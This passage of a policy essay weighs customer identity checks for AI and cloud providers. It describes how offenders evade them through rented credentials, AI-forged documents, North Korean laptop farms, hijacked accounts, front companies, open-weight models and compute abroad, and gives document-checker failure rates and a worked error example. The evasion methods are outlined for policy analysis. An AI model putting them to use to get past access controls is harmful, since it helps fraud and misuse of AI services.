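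Different services need different identity checks. A forum mainly needs to limit accounts and exclude people who break its rules, and an untraceable credential does both. A company that gives a customer a model with few restrictions on hacking needs to know the customer's name and line of work from the start. Sealed names would be most useful for services between these two, such as server rental, where most customers are harmless but investigators sometimes have good reason to identify one. However, no large system has yet shown that key holders can limit unsealing to such cases.

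### Borrowed credentials and people without one

Idena, an earlier system, tested whether its members were human by making them all solve puzzles at the same time. According to Porcelli, some members then rented out their keys to people who controlled many accounts. A credential stored in a phone's secure chip is harder to copy, but its owner can still hand over the phone or approve requests for somebody else.

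Renting credentials is a serious expense for anyone who needs many accounts. In 2010, people solved website puzzles for as little as a dollar per thousand. If renting a credential cost $5, an invented price, 10,000 accounts would cost $50,000, and the renter could lose that money if a website banned them. But $5 would not deter someone planning a single break-in, who needs only one credential. Privacy also makes rentals harder to detect, because each website sees a different pseudonym. If one credential is used on 400 websites in an hour, none of them can see the pattern. An issuer can limit how many tokens it hands out per day, though a low limit would also inconvenience people who browse a lot.

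A program can also use a rented credential to pass as a person. Porcelli deliberately allows people to lend their tokens to an AI agent, within a limit, so a valid token shows that a person vouches for a visit but does not prove that a person is typing.

Some people cannot enrol. A government issuer may require a passport or residence permit, a wallet needs a recent phone, and World's iris scan requires a visit to one of its devices. The EU wallet will be optional, but people without one will lose access to important websites if those sites stop accepting anything else. A French forum that accepted only EU wallets would shut out most Americans and Nigerians. Accepting more issuers would let more people in, but some people could then collect more credentials.

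### How checks spread to more services

A private age check is easier to defend than a passport upload, so lawmakers may be tempted to require it more often. On 17 September 2026, the European Commission proposed the Kids Act, which would ban children under 13 from social media and require parental supervision until 15. *EU Commission proposes broad scope for tiered age assurance* (Burt, 2026) reports that the proposal would also extend age checks to app stores, games and AI services. Member states and the European Parliament have not yet approved the proposal.

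Governments may then try to stop people from getting around the checks. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) warns of pressure to ban VPNs, block Tor or control which operating systems people can install, and mentions a proposed Californian law that would cover even open-source systems such as Linux. These measures would also affect companies whose employees use VPNs to work from home securely, and dissidents who use Tor to avoid arrest. An age check on AI services would do little to prevent the misuse of AI, since an adult attacker could pass it honestly.

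## False identities, stolen accounts and unregulated computing

An attacker who has to prove their name as well as their age needs a forged document, someone else's identity, a verified customer's account or a front company. Attackers can also avoid the check by running a model on their own machines or renting computing from a provider in a country that doesn't require identity checks. There is no reliable count of how much misuse takes each route, but recent prosecutions and a US government test show how offenders get past identity checks and how often some of those checks fail.

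### Forged and AI-generated documents

FinCEN (2024), the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau, warned in November 2024 that criminals were using AI to alter or generate pictures of passports and driving licences. Some combined the pictures with stolen or invented details to create "synthetic identities" for customers who do not exist. Banks had been reporting more of these cases since 2023, and some criminals had opened accounts and laundered money through them.

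Fake documents are cheap. In February 2026 Yurii Nazarenko pleaded guilty over OnlyFake, a website that sold pictures of fake identity documents, including passports from about 56 countries besides the United States. According to the Justice Department's *Creator Of “OnlyFake” Charged And Pleads Guilty*, the site produced at least 10,000 of them between 2021 and 2024 and offered packages of up to 1,000. Nazarenko agreed to forfeit $1.2 million in proceeds, or at most about $120 per document. *Web fraud enters a new age* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that complete synthetic identities were on sale for as little as $200 by September 2026.

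The best public evidence on how often fake documents pass identity checks comes from a 2025 test by the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS). It gave seven document-checking systems genuine cards from Maryland and California and fakes supplied by its own investigators. Five systems accepted more fakes than the department's minimum standard allowed, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*. One system rejected only 0.6 per cent of genuine documents but accepted 13.8 per cent of the fakes. Another rejected more than 97 per cent of genuine documents and still accepted over 10 per cent of the fakes. Microblink had the best result, and reports that its system rejected 3.15 per cent of genuine documents and accepted 0.88 per cent of fakes.

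These rates are for a single attempt, and a forger may make several. If the attempts were independent, ten of them would get at least one fake past the system with the 13.8 per cent rate about 77 per cent of the time, and past Microblink's about 8.5 per cent of the time. This gives providers good reason to limit retries, but limits also shut out honest people, such as the Taiwanese developer whose OpenAI form locked after one mismatch.

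Software that checks faces did better. Ten of the 16 systems that matched selfies to documents met the department's minimum standard. In the separate test for fake faces, Identy.io's software let none through, according to Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners*. The photographed document is the weaker part of the check. A service could avoid much of the problem by reading the signed data on a passport's chip instead. US agencies and Congress are moving towards cryptographic proofs of this kind because of AI fraud and large identity breaches, according to *AI fraud accelerates US’ shift toward cryptographic digital identity* (Kimery, 2026).

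The DHS figures may already be out of date. Entrust (2026), a company that sells identity checks, reported in November that sophisticated document fraud had risen twentyfold during the year. Entrust benefits when customers worry about fraud, and we can't tell from the increase in fakes it detected how many it missed.

### Identities borrowed from real people

Better document checks would not stop someone who uses a real person's identity. North Korea places IT workers in remote jobs at American companies this way, under American names, and uses their wages to fund its government. The employer sends a work laptop to a US address, where a paid accomplice keeps it running so that the worker seems to be in the United States. Investigators call a house full of these laptops a laptop farm.

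In April 2026 a federal judge in Massachusetts sentenced two American accomplices, Kejia Wang to nine years in prison and Zhenxing Wang to seven years and eight months. According to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*, their group used the identities of more than 80 Americans to get jobs at more than 100 companies, and earned North Korea more than $5 million. One overseas member gained access to export-controlled technical data at a defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment.

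Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian who received a five-year sentence in February, ran a website where overseas workers could buy or rent identities. He managed as many as 871 at a time, according to the Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme*.

The latest case became public on 13 October 2026, when the Justice Department (2026) announced charges against 14 people and the seizure of about 187 devices. Prosecutors say two Americans helped a group of North Koreans earn more than $3 million from about 70 companies. Agents had also searched more than 40 homes in Texas in September. In *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms responsible for $3 million*, Greig (2026) reports that the department did not answer when asked whether the searches and the charges were connected.

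Greig also quotes an FBI warning that North Koreans pay Americans to appear on camera, verify false identities and even give fingerprints. A live face scan can't catch this, because the face, the document and the fingerprints can all belong to the same willing person. The employers in these cases interviewed the applicants and then worked with them, and were still deceived. A cloud company that checks a customer once at sign-up is much less likely to notice.

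### Hijacked accounts and machines

An attacker who takes over a verified customer's account benefits from the identity check that customer already passed. Africa Business' *AI Driving Unprecedented Fraud Scale and Sophistication* (2026) cites Smile ID, which sells identity checks in Africa, as saying that fraud attempts at login and other later stages now outnumber those at sign-up by more than five to one. The figure covers attempts rather than successes and comes from one company in one region, but it is consistent with Google's finding in November that criminals were running AI models on hijacked cloud accounts.

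When an account is stolen, the customer record leads investigators to the victim rather than the attacker. The record is still of some use, since the provider can warn the customer and may learn when the thief got in. Stricter checks at sign-up do nothing to prevent these thefts. Providers can help prevent them by protecting logins better, for example with the hardware passkeys that OpenAI requires for its cybersecurity program, and by watching for sudden changes in how a customer uses an account.

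A provider could also require a new selfie whenever an account showed unusual activity. That would stop some thieves, but the company would have to keep a face template for every customer, and those templates would be valuable to other thieves.

Hijacked machines are harder to deal with because the attacker may never log in to a provider. When the Chinese group Volt Typhoon hid behind hijacked routers, for example, internet providers' records would have listed only the routers' owners.

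### Front companies that rent servers or buy chips

The Wangs also set up shell companies, including Hopana Tech LLC and Independent Lab LLC, to make the North Korean workers look like staff of real American businesses. The companies had no employees or operations, but their bank accounts received millions of dollars from the employers, much of which the group then sent overseas.

If companies like these had tried to rent servers under the US government's 2024 cloud proposal, its exemption for American-owned companies might have spared them most questions. A provider that checked the owners could have found two real Americans with real documents. It could have discovered that the business was a sham only by looking into what the company did.

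In the largest suspected case, US policymakers are investigating a connection between the chip-maker Nvidia and the Chinese company Megaspeed. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports of $12 billion in deals between the two companies and says that some of the chips may have gone to China. These reports are allegations and do not establish that Megaspeed was a front. But even a small diversion would matter, because 1 per cent of $12 billion would buy 3,000 chips at an illustrative price of $40,000 each, several times the November 2026 export rule's threshold of about 760 H100s.

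That rule requires exporters and data centres to look into who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers. Johnson reports that it also requires new licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Secretary sees a higher risk that buyers will pass them on. The country rule is easier to enforce than an ownership check because a seller knows where it is sending the chips, even if it doesn't know who controls the buyer. But it also burdens honest companies in those five countries, and smugglers can route chips through other countries.

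### Open-weight models and providers abroad

All the gaps described so far involve a provider that could, in principle, have noticed a problem, but someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it on their own machine has no provider. The developer cannot see that person's requests, suspend their account or take back copies already made.

The attack system exploit_agent ran partly on locally hosted models, so at least part of it could have kept working even if every AI company had verified its users' identities. Moonshot publishes many of its models for download, and in Anthropic's tests in the summer of 2026, its Kimi K2.7 matched the exploit demonstration that prompted US restrictions on Anthropic's own model. One demonstration is not a complete attack, and a weaker model may fail more often or need more help. But an attacker only needs a model good enough to exploit a known flaw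 on an unpatched machine.

A government could try to close this gap by registering everyone who buys a suitable chip, much as many countries register SIM cards. The register would have to cover small purchases, because running a finished model takes few chips. It would miss chips that people already own or buy second-hand, and buyers could still use a front or a borrowed name. It would also intrude on privacy almost as much as identifying every cloud customer.

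Renting computing abroad is simpler for people without hardware. The 2024 US proposal left out foreign providers, and the VPN companies' departure from India shows how quickly a service can move beyond a national rule. Attackers have the most to gain from moving, though other customers move too.

The United States has some influence over foreign data-centre operators that want its newest chips, but much less over small companies that rent out ordinary servers, which are enough for many attacks. A shared international rule would help, but banks have been subject to one for decades and money launderers still find countries that enforce it badly.

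### A worked example of the errors

Suppose a provider has 10 million customers, of whom 1 in 10,000, or 1,000, are attackers. If it checks every customer, catches half the attackers and wrongly refuses 1 per cent of honest customers, it stops 500 attackers and turns away about 100,000 honest people, or 200 for every attacker stopped.

Now suppose the provider checks only 100,000 customers whose behaviour looks risky, for example because they ask a model for working exploits. The result depends on how well it chooses them:

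| Who has to pass the check | Attackers in the group | Attackers caught | Attackers missed overall | Honest customers refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10 million customers | 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 99,990 |
| 100,000 chosen by good warning signs | 600 | 300 | 700 | 994 |
| 100,000 chosen at random | 10 | 5 | 995 | 1,000 |

With good warning signs, the narrower check turns away about three honest people per attacker instead of 200, and the provider holds a hundredth as many identity records, but it misses 200 more attackers. With useless warning signs, the narrower check is as wasteful as the universal one and catches almost nobody. CDT and EPIC make a related point about phone service, asking for specific, evidence-based risk thresholds because vague ones cover too many honest customers and are easier for skilled offenders to get around.

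The assumed error rates are plausible. Microblink's system refused 3.15 per cent of genuine documents in the DHS test, and at that rate about 315,000 honest customers would fail on the first attempt. Many would pass on a second attempt or with a human reviewer's help, but others would fail every time because they lack the right document. CDT and EPIC cite research showing that nearly 29 million voting-age US citizens have no valid driving licence. It is also plausible that a provider with excellent document software would catch half the attackers, if the other half used borrowed identities or stolen accounts.

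The example assumes that every attacker is a customer, which favors the provider in this respect. If 400 of the thousand attackers ran models at home or rented computing abroad, the universal check would catch 300 and still refuse about 100,000 honest people. Some of the 300 would then try again elsewhere.

### What checks achieve against people who can evade them

Supporters of identity checks can accept all of this and still argue that the checks are worthwhile, because evading them costs money, requires accomplices and leaves evidence.

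The Wang case gives a rough idea of the cost. The six American accomplices received nearly $700,000, or about 14 per cent of the $5 million the scheme earned, and the scheme stayed profitable. As with rented credentials, evasion costs most for people who need many accounts. At $200 each, 1,000 synthetic identities would cost a spammer $200,000.

The need for accomplices may be a bigger benefit of identity checks. US courts can try the Americans who keep the laptops, but most of the North Korean workers are beyond their reach. Both people arrested in the October case are American. Eight other people charged in the Wang case were still at large in April. If employers had never cared where a worker lived or whose name was on the documents, the North Koreans would not have needed help inside the United States, and prosecutors would have had fewer people to arrest. Yet the scheme has survived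 years of arrests. Agents raided nearly 30 laptop farms in 16 states in 2025, and a year later they still had more than 40 homes to search in Texas alone.

Records can also expose a fake after it has passed an identity check. CDT and EPIC cite the 2024 FinCEN alert as evidence that fraudsters can produce false or dead-end documents. The same alert says that banks often detect AI-generated documents by rechecking the files from when the customer opened the account. A reviewer may find the customer's photo in an online gallery of computer-generated faces, or see that several similar accounts are acting together. This supports keeping some records for a while, which conflicts with the privacy advice to delete them at once. A provider could keep images for a few weeks and only for risky accounts, but the alert does not say how long banks had usually held the fake documents before detecting them.

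Careless offenders are the easiest to catch, but the risk of being caught does not always deter them. The Justice Department's *Third defendant sentenced* describes Austad, one of three people imprisoned for hacking a fantasy sports and betting website. He knew about the investigation by December 2022 and joked about it in messages that prosecutors later quoted. In May 2023 he wrote, "Like we didnt know the risk when we started lol". He also left evidence in cryptocurrency accounts he controlled, which had received about $465,000, including proceeds of his crimes.

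None of these cases shows that a compulsory identity check caught anyone. Investigators in the Wang case seized 29 financial accounts, but the Justice Department does not say that the account-opening records led to the arrests, and the accounts held only tens of thousands of dollars. There appears to be no public report of an identity check at a cloud or AI company leading to an arrest or stopping an AI-enabled attack. Such cases may exist, since police and companies often keep their methods secret, but governments that want to extend the checks have an interest in publicizing successes, even with the names removed.
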